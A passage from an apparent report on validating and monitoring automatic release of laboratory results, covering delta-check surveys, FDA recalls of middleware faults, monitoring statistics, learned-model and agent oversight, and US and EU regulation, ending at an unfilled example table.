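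Çinpolat could not calculate a false-release rate, because nobody had compared the software's decisions with a reviewer's on every sample. Reviewers found one kind of false release while they were still checking the software's work. Unstable voltage and changes in the water supply had slightly shifted some electrolyte results, such as sodium. The shifts were too small for the delta check to catch, and the limit check let them through because the laboratory had widened the reference ranges by the total allowable error. The laboratory went back to the original reference ranges, which hold more results for review, but a small shift in a patient with a mid-range sodium would still pass.

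*Autoverification Improved Process Efficiency, Reduced Staff Workload, and Enhanced Staff Satisfaction* (Nuanin, Tientadakul and colleagues, 2020) reports 7 errors in 848,377 tests at a Bangkok hospital in a month before autoverification was launched, and 1 in 870,511 in a month afterwards (p = 0.037). Part of the fall may be real, since software doesn't make a tired reviewer's slips. But the counts came from incident reports and complaints. After launch, nobody looked at about 65% of the test reports before they went out, so the laboratory also had fewer chances to find an error.

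In the test before launch, the reviewers would have held only eight of the 500 reports, and the rules held all eight. Eight reports are too few to rule out a high miss rate, because a rule set that missed 30% of such reports would still have a 6% chance of catching all eight.

### What delta-check alerts turn out to be

Held results leave better evidence than released ones, because somebody is supposed to look at them. Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, asked 49 laboratories to record what happened after each delta-check alert, for up to 60 days or 100 cases. The survey was part of Q-Probes, a programme in which the College of American Pathologists compares laboratories' practices. It covered 6,541 alerts in 4,505 testing episodes, and staff found these problems:

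| Problem | Number | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Interference, such as haemolysis | 77 | 1.7% |
| Contamination | 62 | 1.4% |
| Clotting | 51 | 1.1% |
| Mislabelled specimen | 12 | 0.3% |
| Error in the measurement | 5 | 0.1% |
| Other | 27 | 0.6% |
| All | 234 | 5.2% |

Most of the other alerts came from real changes in the patient, such as illness, treatment or a transfusion. Only one episode in 375 revealed a specimen mix-up. Talbert told CAP Today that this was the notable result, because he had thought of delta checks as a way to catch misidentified specimens.

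The survey also reverses the ranking from the Calgary simulation, in which the creatinine check detected most of the planted swaps and the potassium check only a tenth. In the survey, 14% of investigated potassium alerts revealed a problem, compared with 2.5% of creatinine alerts. Haemolysis, drip fluid and EDTA all change potassium, and they were far more common than mix-ups. A laboratory that chose its delta checks by planting only mix-ups would have rejected the potassium check, one of the most useful. A useful learned model could be rejected in the same way, so a set of planted errors should reflect how often each type occurs.

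Staff responses to the alerts varied widely. In the median laboratory, staff reviewed the patient's clinical information in 38% of episodes, repeated the test in 25% and did nothing in 15%. In a tenth of the laboratories, they left almost 80% or more of the alerts uninvestigated. Overall, staff reported the result unchanged and without comment in 56% of episodes and withheld it in only 3%.

Staff also checked the current specimen 36 times as often as the previous one, although 24% of the problems were in the previous one. The count of 12 mislabelled specimens is therefore a minimum. Schifman suggested that fetching an old tube may be too much trouble.

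Because of these habits, validation studies that count every hold as a caught error can overstate how many errors are stopped. If staff ignore four alerts in five, most mix-ups will still reach the patient's record, even if the model detects every one.

### Recalls of laboratory software

Public records of software failures come mostly from manufacturers. When a company corrects a fault in a medical device sold in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a recall notice. Customers usually keep the software and install a correction or change a setting.

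Several FDA notices concern automatic release. FDA (2003) warned that one laboratory information system could issue reports without checking them or marking dangerous values when staff used three particular functions together. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Instrument Manager software* (2011) describes middleware that did not always retrieve a patient's most recent previous result, so a delta check could have used the wrong comparison. A 2018 FDA notice concerned control results that the software failed to process, which could make autoverification rules work incorrectly.

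FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Cobas infinity central lab; Cobas infinity core* (2021) describes a failure of the haemolysis hold. Roche's middleware flags each result that haemolysis, icterus or lipaemia could affect, then waits for the sample's indices before deciding whether to release the result. Under certain conditions, a software error removed the flag, so the middleware could release a result from a poor sample. Months later, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall cobas infinity central lab* (2021), Roche warned that the same product could replace a measured result with an automatic one, which the laboratory's database might release as a false positive or negative.

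In all these cases, the laboratory's own rules could have been correct. The faults were in software that supplied the rules with data or acted on their decisions, and a learned model would depend on the same software. Three failures show in more detail how such faults get past validation.

**A missing date of birth.** An unconscious patient may arrive without a known date of birth. Some laboratory databases leave the field blank, and others fill in 1 January 1900. Beckman Coulter's middleware, REMISOL Advance, receives test orders through one of two drivers, programs that translate messages between systems. One driver handled a blank field correctly but read 1 January 1900 as an age of 0 days. The other did the reverse. Beckman Coulter's *Vigtig sikkerhedsmeddelelse (FSN)* (2025), the company's warning to Danish customers, explains that this error could make the software apply the wrong reference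 range and rules, and release a wrong result automatically. A bilirubin level that suggests liver disease in an adult, for example, can be normal in a newborn.

Health Canada's *REMISOL Advance* lists affected versions from 1.1 to 2.3. A tester who followed the Croatian advice and tried patients on either side of each age boundary could have found the fault only if one test patient had no date of birth. Even then, the result depended on the combination of database and driver, so a clean test at one hospital did not rule out the fault at another. Among other remedies, the company suggested changing the default date to 2 January 1900, which the software reads correctly.

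**A replaced HIV result.** The second fault affected a later version of the same product. A combined HIV test looks for antibodies to the virus and for one of the virus's proteins, and the analyser sends an overall result along with the sub-results. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall REMISOL Advance* (2026) reports that, with one type of driver, the software could replace the overall result with a sub-result. Someone infected a few weeks ago may have the viral protein but no antibodies yet, so if the antibody result replaced the overall one, that person's report would be negative.

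A limit check can't catch this, because a negative result is what the laboratory expects from most patients. A logic test in which the tester types in the overall result can't catch it either, because the fault occurs before that point. Beckman Coulter told laboratories with the affected setting to stop releasing these tests automatically and to review results they had already sent out. The fault affected 20 systems in the United States and eight other countries.

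Titus gives more detail on why Mayo Clinic's validation missed the unfamiliar haemolysis message from its new instrument. Laboratories can test middleware "dry", with simulated data, or "wet", by sending a real specimen through the whole system. Dry testing is cheap and covers almost every scenario, but the tester has to supply the messages the instrument would send. Block says wet testing would have revealed Mayo's new message. However, wet testing uses up reagents and specimens, and it cannot reproduce some scenarios.

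Mayo had done too little wet testing. The project coincided with the pandemic, some of the staff who had built and maintained the rules had left, and the new instruments were so similar to the old ones that everyone felt safe. The laboratory has since decided to specify in writing which changes need dry tests, wet tests or both, and who is responsible.

Recall notices describe how a fault can produce a wrong result, but they rarely give the number of wrong results released. They are therefore good evidence of the kinds of failure that occur, but not of how common those failures are. According to Yu in *Risks Associated with Laboratory Informatics*, the record is thin partly because most laboratory information systems and middleware did not need FDA clearance at the time, so users had no duty to report errors and the agency did not track them.

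### What an absence of complaints proves

Jin and colleagues cite more than 3.5 million automatic reports with no clinical complaint as evidence that their system is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a wrong report leads to a complaint. If each wrong report leads to a complaint with probability c, the chance that E wrong reports produce no complaint is (1 − c)^E. The table gives the largest number of wrong reports that would still leave a 5% chance of no complaint, using the same reasoning as the 3/n rule.

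| Share of errors that lead to a complaint | Wrong reports that fit the record | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

Nobody has measured this share for autoverification, but some incidents that Yu lists suggest its size. At one laboratory, a software upgrade reset an instrument's default setting, and the laboratory system began to read "greater than" as "less than" in drug measurements. The error affected 187 results over seven weeks before anyone detected it. If 187 errors in a row produced no complaint, the share for errors of that kind is probably below 1.6%. In another case, a missing calibration value made 1,620 clotting results 8% too low over two months, which by the same calculation implies a share below 0.2%. These cases may be unusual, since an error that a doctor notices on the first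 day rarely gets published. Still, they suggest that 1% is a reasonable assumption, and perhaps too high.

Doctors may also notice an error without reporting it. Nikola Baumann of Mayo Clinic told Fantz, in *Large-Scale Testing Errors*, that clinicians who doubt a result often repeat the test, accept the new result if it makes sense and never tell the laboratory. Most errors also do little of the harm that would prompt a complaint. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory* cites a Canadian study of 12,278 reported incidents, of which 95.9% caused little or no harm and 0.44% caused severe harm. Errors after the measurement carried the highest risk of severe harm.

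The share of errors that doctors complain about must also differ between kinds of error. Suppose they complain about half of all absurd results, such as a potassium of 15 in a healthy outpatient. Then 3.5 million reports without a complaint could contain only about four such results. The lack of complaints puts no useful limit on the number of false normal results, because a doctor who receives one has no reason to complain. At the turn of the millennium, a software fault made a program miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome. It missed 158 high-risk pregnancies in five months, and each of the women received a reassuring result.

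The number of errors a laboratory records also depends on how hard it looks for them. *Analysis and actions after laboratory errors in a Chinese university hospital* counts 51 errors in eight years, seven of them linked to the laboratory information system. Baumann's laboratory at Mayo, which reported 5.4 million results a year, in one year detected 15 errors that each affected more than 20 patients. It caught and corrected most of them in real time. Baumann found a rising error count encouraging, because it meant staff were catching more, and warned that laboratories with the lowest error rates may have the worst detection.

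### What each monitoring method can detect

Control samples detect errors in the measurement, though not immediately. If staff run controls every eight hours, a fault that begins just after one control can affect eight hours of patients' results before the next. Controls also lack much of what real samples contain. CAP Today's *Finding and fixing large scale laboratory errors* describes a patient whose chloride seemed dangerously high. The laboratory repeated the test and got the same answer. After a junior doctor asked whether something could be interfering, staff traced the result to a drug that is not in control samples and that affected only the emergency laboratory's analyser.

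A running average uses patient results as the control. The software averages the latest N results for a test and raises an alarm if the average moves too far from its usual value. The average varies much less than individual results do, with a standard deviation of s/√N, where s is the standard deviation between patients.

Suppose sodium results have a standard deviation of 3 mmol/L and the software averages them in blocks of 50. The averages then have a standard deviation of 3/√50 = 0.42 mmol/L, and an alarm set at three times that value goes off when the average moves by 1.27 mmol/L. If the analyser starts to read 2 mmol/L too high, a block of 50 affected results has a 96% chance of triggering the alarm, even if none of them looks unusual on its own. A mix-up that changes one patient's sodium by 10 mmol/L moves the average by only 0.2 mmol/L and goes unnoticed.

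Tests that vary more between patients need larger blocks, so more wrong results go out before the alarm goes off. The average can also move because the patients have changed, for example when a dialysis clinic sends in its samples. Çinpolat, whose laboratory had no such monitoring, suggests basing it on outpatient results for electrolytes, calcium and magnesium.

A recent British case shows how much harm a small shift in test results can do. HbA1c is a measure of average blood sugar that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. The UK regulator MHRA's notice *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025) reports that one type of analyser was reading too high and that doctors had wrongly diagnosed some patients as diabetic or pre-diabetic. The first reports came in April 2024, and more than a year later the error might still have been occurring in some laboratories. The Independent reported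 that 16 hospital trusts used the machines and that at least 55,000 tests needed repeating. According to Medical Brief, NHS England said diagnoses of type 2 diabetes rose by 10,000 in 2024, 4% more than expected.

This was a fault in the analyser, and nobody has shown that autoverification contributed. But a limit check would pass a slightly high HbA1c because it is an ordinary result. If HbA1c varies by 15 mmol/mol between patients and the analyser reads 2 mmol/mol too high, a running average of 50 results would hardly ever detect the error, while an average of 1,000 would have an 89% chance of detecting it.

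The evidence against the analyser came partly from disagreements between instruments and from external quality assessment, in which an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. Such assessment can reveal a bias that a laboratory's own controls miss, but Yu notes that software errors can go undetected for months because controls and outside samples are usually ineffective against them. A laboratory could make the outside sample more useful by ordering it under an invented patient's name, so that staff don't recognise it and it passes through the same software as real patients' samples. A deliberately haemolysed sample sent this way would have shown Mayo that its hold was broken.

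Periodic revalidation can also find broken rules, but slowly. A fault that begins at a random time runs for six months on average before the next yearly check. Most of the incidents for which Yu gives a duration lasted between seven weeks and five months, so they could have begun and ended between two checks.

Counting how often each rule holds a result takes less work. Based on Mayo's figures for the liver enzyme AST, the haemolysis rule should hold about three AST results a week. If the rule is working, the probability that it holds none is about 5% for one week and 0.2% for two. A laboratory tracking this count would probably notice a broken AST rule within a fortnight. The method works poorly for rules that rarely apply. A rule that normally holds two results a year would have to hold none for 18 months before anyone could conclude with 95% confidence that it was broken.

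| Method | Analyser reads too high | One specimen mix-up | Rule stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control samples | yes, at the next control | no | no |
| Running average | yes, if the shift is large enough | no | rarely |
| Outside samples | yes, a few times a year | no | only if they pass through the rules |
| Yearly revalidation | sometimes | rarely | yes, at the next check |
| Count of holds per rule | sometimes | no | yes, if the rule often applies |

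None of these methods reliably detects a single mix-up, so the laboratory depends on its release rules and on doctors who question a result.

### Monitoring a learned model

*Validating, Implementing, and Monitoring Machine Learning Solutions in the Clinical Laboratory* (2024) advises laboratories to monitor learned models routinely for declining performance. The reanalysis of 84 negative cases by senior staff at the leukaemia laboratory is one example. There are few others, so most of what follows is inferred from how the models and the older monitoring methods work.

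Learned models are exposed to the same shifts in the analyser as written rules. In *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, Yesil, Talli and colleagues measured the effect of such shifts on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used blood counts and a measure of inflammation from 104 outpatients and 107 patients on acute wards. They altered these results in 26 combinations, by amounts that laboratory quality standards accept (up to 7.7% for white cells, for example). The AUC fell from 0.906 on the original data to 0.878 in the worst case, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

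This is mildly reassuring, but the study was small. The interval around the original AUC ran from 0.81 to 0.99, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate decline. AUC is also a poor measure of this kind of damage, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model holds every potassium above 6.0 and the analyser starts to read 3% too low, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. But the model now releases results without review for samples with a true potassium between 6.0 and about 6.18. A laboratory that releases results at a fixed threshold should therefore measure how many decisions a shift would change.

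When a written rule begins to hold too many or too few results, the laboratory can identify it by counting the holds from each rule, but a learned model gives only one total. Suppose a new analyser reports mean cell volume 2 femtolitres higher than the old one. Red cells would appear larger than before in every patient with an earlier result, and a model that detects sample mix-ups would raise more alarms. Staff would know that something had changed, but not which of the model's inputs was responsible. To find out, they could rerun the week's cases, shifting the values of one input at a time so that their average matched the earlier one, until the number of alarms returned to normal.

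Monitoring the inputs directly is faster. For each field, the laboratory can track the average, the share of missing values and any new codes. A sudden increase in patients aged 0 days would have exposed the birth-date fault in any hospital with enough such patients. A new haemolysis message or image format would have been detectable on the first day.

Silent updates need a different test, because the inputs stay the same. The laboratory can check for them by running the stored cases it uses to compare two versions every day. With 500 cases and a usual difference of 4% between runs, about 20 decisions will change on an ordinary day, and 40 would be a strong sign that the vendor has altered something. Stored cases can't reveal drift in patients or analysers, since they never change. Using both methods helps to locate a problem. If more decisions than usual change on the stored cases, the model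 or its servers have changed. If the inputs shift but the stored cases show only the usual differences, the cause lies in the laboratory or its patients.

A model can also make a new kind of error while its inputs and stored decisions look normal. Only people who recheck released results can find such errors, and finding them takes time. Suppose a laboratory that issues 80,000 automatic reports a day rechecks 100 of them at random, and the false-release rate rises to 1 in 1,000. Even if reviewers recognise every error, they will need ten days on average to find the first one, and by then about 800 wrong reports will have gone out.

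Rechecking released results also helps if the laboratory retrains its model. Reviewers mostly see held results, so their corrections mostly concern holds. If the model starts to release results from contaminated samples, fewer of these results will reach a reviewer, and more of them will be labelled as correct in the next training set. The retrained model may then release even more. Random rechecks of released results can counteract this if the laboratory includes them in the training data, weighted to reflect how few it checked.

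After finding a fault, the laboratory has to identify the affected patients. Baumann pointed out how hard this becomes when an error has affected 1 in 500 results over two years. With a written rule, staff can often search the database, for example for every potassium result released despite a haemolysis index above 100. With a fixed learned model, they can run the corrected version on the stored inputs and list the results it would have held. An agent may decide differently on a second run, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that made the original decisions. The laboratory therefore needs to have recorded the model version, all the agent's inputs and its decision at the time of each decision. Without this record, it may have to recall every patient whose result the agent released.

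## What regulators require and what they could demand

A US laboratory that finds errors in results it has already sent out must promptly tell whoever ordered the tests, issue corrected reports and keep both versions. The regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require this. Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, describes CLIA as a response to negligent laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s, particularly those that missed diagnoses on cervical smears. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the regulations, which date mainly from 1992 and make each laboratory responsible for proving that its own procedures work.

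### What laboratories must prove about written rules

42 CFR 493.1253 requires a laboratory to show how well a new test performs before reporting patients' results from it. If FDA has cleared the test and the laboratory has not modified it, staff must show that they can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and measuring range, and that the normal ranges suit their own patients. If the laboratory built or modified the test, staff must establish these figures themselves and find out which substances interfere with it. Under 493.1255, staff must verify the calibration with low, middle and high samples at least every six months and after certain changes, such as the replacement of a critical part.

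Neither rule mentions autoverification. Section 493.1291 comes closest, requiring an adequate system for sending results accurately, reliably and promptly from data entry to the final report, including results that pass through connected software. It addresses failures like the middleware fault that replaced an HIV test's overall result with a sub-result.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is more specific. It accredits more than 8,300 laboratories, and its inspection replaces the government's in those laboratories. CAP's checklist has long included items on autoverification, and ISO 15189:2022, the international standard for medical laboratories, also includes them.

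| | CLIA regulations | CAP checklist | ISO 15189:2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | performance of each test; accurate transmission of results | validation of the rules; director's approval | validation and approval of the release criteria |
| Retesting | calibration, at least every six months and after certain changes | rules, yearly and after any change that could affect them | criteria, regularly and after changes to the reporting system |
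| Records | original and corrected reports | which results the software released, and when | which results the software held, who reviewed them and when |
| Off-switch | none specified | rapid suspension | rapid suspension |

CAP also expects the software to check control results, instrument flags and whether a result is within an acceptable range before releasing it, and to apply every delta check that staff would apply by hand. But none of the three sets a maximum rate of false releases or a minimum number of test cases, so a director could comply with 50 cases or 5,000. The Chinese standard is unusual in giving numbers (50,000 reports and 100% accuracy).

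The burden of validation fell on the laboratory director partly because FDA had little to review. Vendors sold middleware that ran rules, but the laboratory wrote most of the rules itself. FDA put software that stores and processes laboratory data in its lowest risk class, which is exempt from premarket review. Even if FDA had approved a rule set, the approval would have been little evidence of how the rules worked with another hospital's instruments and patients.

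The director was also well placed to do the job, because a director can read a limit check, have a technologist test it and change it the same afternoon. CLIA gives directors a strong reason to be careful, since the owner or operator of a laboratory that loses its certificate may not run another for two years.

When a laboratory buys a learned model from a vendor, the director still has the duty but may no longer have the knowledge to fulfil it. ISO 15189 requires that the people who authorise release understand the criteria. That requirement is reasonable for a delta check, but it's unclear what would satisfy it for a language model.

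### The rules for learned software

How US law treats a release agent depends largely on who made it. If a vendor sells it, FDA may treat it as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that only stores, transfers or displays laboratory results, but not software intended to analyse them. It also exempts some software that advises clinicians, as long as they can review the basis for the advice. An agent that releases a potassium result without human review isn't advising anyone, so it would have difficulty qualifying for that exemption. FDA might still class it as low-risk data processing, like the older rule engines. The agency does not seem to have decided such a case publicly.

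A laboratory that builds its own agent may avoid FDA review. ADLM reports that a federal court struck down FDA's 2024 rule to bring laboratories' own tests under its device regulations, and that the agency then restored its earlier regulations. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a party to the case, interprets the judgment to mean that laboratory-developed procedures are not devices and that only CLIA governs them (AMP, 2026). In a 2025 letter to FDA, ADLM said the boundary needs more discussion where such tests include software. Two hospitals could therefore run nearly identical agents, only one of which had undergone premarket review.

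In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance for AI that does count as a device. It recommends that makers describe their training and test data, report performance in relevant patient groups, and plan how to monitor the product after sale. In a letter to the US health department, CAP (2026) asked FDA to go further and require labels to state how a laboratory should verify the product and what figures it should reach.

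The FDA can also approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how each will be tested and introduced, and assesses the risks. If the vendor follows the plan, it doesn't need a new application for each change.

This could work well for the contamination detector that its vendor retrains every quarter. The plan might allow retraining on new data if the new version catches at least 90% of contaminated samples and passes at least 98% of clean ones in a test set the developers have never seen. A vendor whose agent runs on another company's language model has a harder task, because it can't describe changes the other company hasn't announced. It could list "a new underlying model" as a planned change, but FDA expects plans to be specific, and such a change could affect every decision the agent makes.

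An approved plan also doesn't replace local testing. CAP points out that laboratories depend on information from these plans when a device changes repeatedly, and that CLIA still requires laboratories to verify how the device performs with their own patients.

The EU's regulation on laboratory test devices has applied since May 2022. Older products have until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 to comply, depending on their risk class, but a newly developed agent that counts as a device gets no such delay. A hospital laboratory may build a device for its own use if it has a suitable quality system and follows ISO 15189 or equivalent national rules. From the end of 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent commercial product would meet its patients' needs.

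The AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need approval from an outside assessor, a group that includes most laboratory test devices above the lowest risk class. These duties include risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them from 2 August 2027, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move the date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Devices that a hospital builds for itself don't go to an outside assessor, so they seem to fall outside this part of the Act. As in the United States, who makes a device may affect how it is regulated more than the risk to the patient does.

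ISO is also preparing a standard on AI in medical laboratories, ISO/DIS 24051-1. It is still a draft (DIS) that national standards bodies comment and vote on, so its text can change and no laboratory has to follow it yet.

### The 2026 request for information

On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the public how to modernise the CLIA regulations. The request, file number CMS-3485-NC, changed no rules. Comments closed on September 14.

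The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) lists the agencies' questions about AI and the interpretation of results after measurement. The agencies asked how laboratories use algorithms at this stage and how they verify that the software works. They also asked whether the rules for complex tests should cover automation, cloud analysis and AI. None of the listed questions mentions autoverification, although the first is broad enough to include it.

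Another set of questions concerned "data-only facilities", companies that interpret laboratory data without handling specimens. CMS had received inquiries about whether they need a CLIA certificate, according to *CMS RFI* (2026), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, which summarises policy documents partly with ChatGPT. The agencies asked what these facilities do to help produce results. According to Epstein Becker Green, the general view, based on earlier CMS guidance, is that facilities that only analyse data are outside CLIA.

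A federal advisory workgroup had taken a different view. Comments in its final report, published by CDC (2024), state that testing continues through data interpretation and reporting, even when the interpretation happens elsewhere. The workgroup also discussed changing the definition of "test system", which lists instructions, instruments, equipment, reagents and supplies but not software. In 2025, the health department dissolved the committee that the workgroup advised.

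New rules may not be stricter. Sundling reports that the American Society for Clinical Pathology expects CMS to follow the request with a proposal to deregulate. In Congress, the Enhancing CLIA Act of 2026 (H.R. 8890) would put laboratories' own tests under CLIA instead of device law. According to the blog's summary, it would also cover analysis by outside software and require laboratories to report serious test errors.

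### Whether software analysis needs a laboratory

Two weeks before the request, CMS had already argued in a payment proposal that some software analyses of laboratory data were not laboratory tests and that companies without a CLIA certificate could perform them. It proposed moving the ten billing codes for these analyses from Medicare's laboratory fee schedule to its hospital outpatient system, where patients pay part of the cost.

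There is a reasonable case for this. CLIA covers facilities that examine material from the human body, and a company that reanalyses a stored genome sequence never receives any. Before the reanalysis, the laboratory has already handled the specimen, checked the quality of the measurement and issued its result. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Revisited* (2026) adds CMS's argument that if software can analyse a CT scan outside a laboratory, software should also be able to analyse laboratory data outside one.

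Laboratory organisations almost all opposed the change. The strongest technical objection came from ADLM (2026), which told CMS that laboratory data often can't be interpreted without knowing how they were produced. Different methods give different numbers for the same substance, and the colours of a digitised tissue slide depend on the stain and the scanner. A model trained on one laboratory's data may therefore be wrong on another's, and somebody has to notice when it is. ADLM accepted that one of the ten codes was an exception, so the dispute is partly about which codes the objection applies to.

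The American Clinical Laboratory Association objected that CMS had classified the tests from their descriptions alone. According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *OPPS Rule* (2026), one code involved growing tumour cells, another required sequencing a new specimen, and a third no longer existed. As a compromise, the association proposed that CMS keep paying for the analyses as laboratory tests, but only when a certified and accredited laboratory performs them.

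For autoverification, whether CMS treats the vendor as a laboratory matters most when the agent runs on the vendor's servers. The hospital laboratory issues the report and remains responsible for it either way. If the vendor counts as a laboratory, inspectors could examine its records and its staff would need suitable qualifications. If it counts as an ordinary software supplier, the hospital can obtain only what its contract provides for. An inspector investigating a false release might then find that the hospital has the agent's decision but not the model version that made it.

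### How far existing oversight can stretch

ADLM argues that laboratories already know how to manage a process that is usually right but can drift. In its letter to FDA, it compares each part of laboratory quality control with a need in AI. Laboratories establish accuracy and reproducibility before they use a test, measure control samples at least daily, look for gradual shifts, and analyse blinded samples for an outside organisation. An agent could go through the same stages, with stored cases as its daily controls. CLIA also requires precision, which means close agreement between repeated measurements, and this could be tested by running the agent repeatedly on the same case.

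An advantage of this approach is that the inspectors, outside testing schemes and record-keeping habits already exist. ADLM (2026) told CMS in September that AI tools should remain subject to the same expertise, validation and monitoring as other laboratory testing. In February, ADLM (2026) had also urged policymakers to update CLIA to address AI explicitly and to convene experts to agree on validation standards.

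The comparison is weakest where laboratories rely on a few measurements to cover a whole range. An analyser that measures potassium correctly at 2, 5 and 8 mmol/L will almost certainly measure 6 correctly too, because its signal changes smoothly with concentration. This is why CLIA can accept low, middle and high samples as a check on calibration. But an agent that handles three ward notes correctly may still misread the fourth, so laboratories can use ADLM's stages for an agent but will need far more cases at each stage.

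In *CLIA's future is on the table* (2026), CAP recommends keeping the regulations technology-neutral and within the existing specialties, rather than writing AI into them. A detailed rule about language models could be out of date before it took effect. The 1992 regulations are some evidence for technology-neutral rules, since laboratories have used them for decades with methods that hardly existed when officials wrote them.

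CAP also demands that makers not withhold information a laboratory needs to validate or monitor their systems, and that a pathologist oversee laboratory AI and remain responsible for the diagnosis. In its February letter, CAP argued that developers should share liability, because physicians can't control how a model changes after installation. The health department had proposed to drop a requirement that certain software developers disclose how their predictive tools work, and CAP asked it to keep the requirement.

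Disclosure would solve some problems, because a laboratory needs to know which version it is running, when it will change and which patients were missing from the tests. But even a full description of a language model's training data would not show whether the model will hold the result from a particular contaminated sample. The pathologist in charge also can't review results that the agent releases on its own. As with written rules, the pathologist would be responsible for the validation and the limits, so the quality of the evidence still matters.

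Neutral wording can also leave gaps. The six-month calibration check works for analysers, because they drift slowly and the laboratory replaces their parts itself, but not for an agent that a vendor can update without notice. A neutral rule could cover both only if it required retesting after any change that might affect results, including changes the laboratory didn't make.

Lotz and Wenzel argue that validating an agent's tools doesn't validate its choices among them, and the case for a new kind of oversight begins there. CLIA requires laboratories to define a test and establish how it performs, but an agent may take a different path for each patient. Some faults are also easier to detect across laboratories than within one. If 300 hospitals use the same model and an update causes one wrong release a month in each, every hospital might miss the pattern, but a regulator that receives all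 300 reports could notice it. Supporters of new oversight could point to aviation, where authorities collect incident reports across airlines.

A new body would, however, add work for laboratories that are already inspected, and ADLM opposed FDA's 2024 rule because it would have duplicated existing oversight. Agents also have no record yet of releasing laboratory results, so there is no experience on which to base the new system's design. Existing oversight might provide much of the same benefit if it required model providers to announce changes and included a shared register of false releases by model version. The error reporting in H.R. 8890 could be a start if the reports identify the software.

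### Seven possible demands

A regulator need not settle this dispute before asking for evidence. The table lists demands that follow from the experiments and failures described earlier.

| Demand | Who would supply it | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits the agent cannot override | laboratory | correct results stay on hold | errors that no rule describes |
| Repeated runs of a named version | vendor and laboratory | writing the cases | mistakes nobody thought to test |
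| Detection rates for planted errors | independent tester | realistic patient records | unfamiliar kinds of error |
| Local parallel run | laboratory | months of full human review | rare errors and those reviewers can't see |
| Retesting after updates | vendor and laboratory | repeated work | changes nobody announces |
| Blinded outside samples | testing scheme | complete invented patients | anything rare |
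| Complete logs | vendor and laboratory | storage, privacy protection | nothing is prevented, only traced |

**Fixed limits** are the simplest demand and the only one that stops an error before it reaches a doctor. Regulators could let the agent hold results that the written rules would release, but forbid it to release any that they would hold. An inspector can check this in the middleware's settings without understanding the model. The difficulty is commercial, because laboratories could not use the agent to reduce false holds. A regulator could allow exceptions for individual rules, each supported by its own evidence. For example, an agent might be allowed to overrule the delta check after dialysis but never the haemolysis limit.

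For **repeated runs**, the regulator should ask how many wrong decisions the agent made on each test case, since an average can hide a danger the agent always misses. Computing is unlikely to be the main expense. At an assumed five cents each, the repeated runs calculated earlier for the Hatay laboratory's test cases would cost about $1,000. A vendor could supply results for common dangers such as EDTA, and the laboratory could add cases that depend on its own instruments. The report must identify the model, instructions, tools and hardware.

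**Planted errors** need a confidence limit on the detection rate, because a small test can overstate it. An agent that catches 19 of 20 mix-ups scores 95%, but its true rate could be as low as 78% (one-sided 95% limit). The 59 cases per type suggested earlier would remove much of this uncertainty. If each case takes 20 minutes to prepare, a set of 413 takes about 140 hours, which is too much for a small laboratory but manageable for an organisation that serves hundreds of laboratories. That organisation could also keep the cases secret and replace them after each round.

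A **local parallel run** takes the most work, because people must still review every result. It is also the only demand likely to reveal that a particular analyser sends a message the agent doesn't recognise. Hospitals that use the same agent could pool their results and each do a shorter run, which would help small laboratories collect enough cases. The regulator should then require each hospital to send some real samples through its whole system, because pooled data would not show a fault in one hospital's connections. It should also set the length of the run in both days and reports, for the same reasons that "and/or" is a weakness in the Chinese standard.

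**Retesting after updates** has a precedent in CLIA's calibration rule, which lists the events that require a new check. A model update could become one of those events. But a new parallel run after every quarterly update would be impractical. A workable rule would require every new version to pass tests on the stored cases and the planted errors, and would require a new parallel run only if the new version changed more decisions than rerunning the old version did.

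This depends on vendors keeping the old version available while the laboratory tests the new one. Facchini found that providers can withdraw a model without notice. A regulator could require three months' notice, or laboratories could make it a condition of purchase. The laboratory would still have to run some stored cases every day to catch unannounced changes.

**Blinded outside samples** would fit easily into the present system. For most tests, CLIA already requires laboratories to analyse five samples from an approved scheme three times a year and get at least four right each time. An agent would need far more samples, because one that mishandles 10% of such cases would still have a 92% chance of passing each round. Even 15 correct answers in a year would show with 95% confidence only that it mishandles fewer than 18% of them.

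Such a scheme becomes much more informative if the organisers combine the answers. If 200 laboratories use the same version and receive the same 15 cases, each case gets 200 runs, enough for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs on 1.5% of runs. If each laboratory receives different cases, the scheme tests 3,000 situations in a year. No hospital could do this alone, which is a good argument for ADLM's proposal.

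The samples would have to include whole patient records, with notes and earlier results, in each hospital's own format. CMS would also need to decide whether an agent's host counts as a laboratory. CLIA forbids laboratories to send these samples to another laboratory for analysis, so if the host counts as one, using the agent on them might break the rule.

**Complete logs** cost comparatively little, but a regulator has to specify how long to keep them. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Some of the software errors Yu describes went undetected for almost that long, and tracing the patients took more time. CLIA requires laboratories to keep test reports for at least two years, which would be a more sensible minimum for the logs too. The agent's explanation of a decision is worth keeping, but it is not reliable evidence of why the agent made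 that decision.

### An illustrative evidence file

The table below shows what a hospital might give an inspector before it lets an agent release potassium results. The hospital and all its figures are invented, and the percentages in brackets are one-sided 95% limits.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
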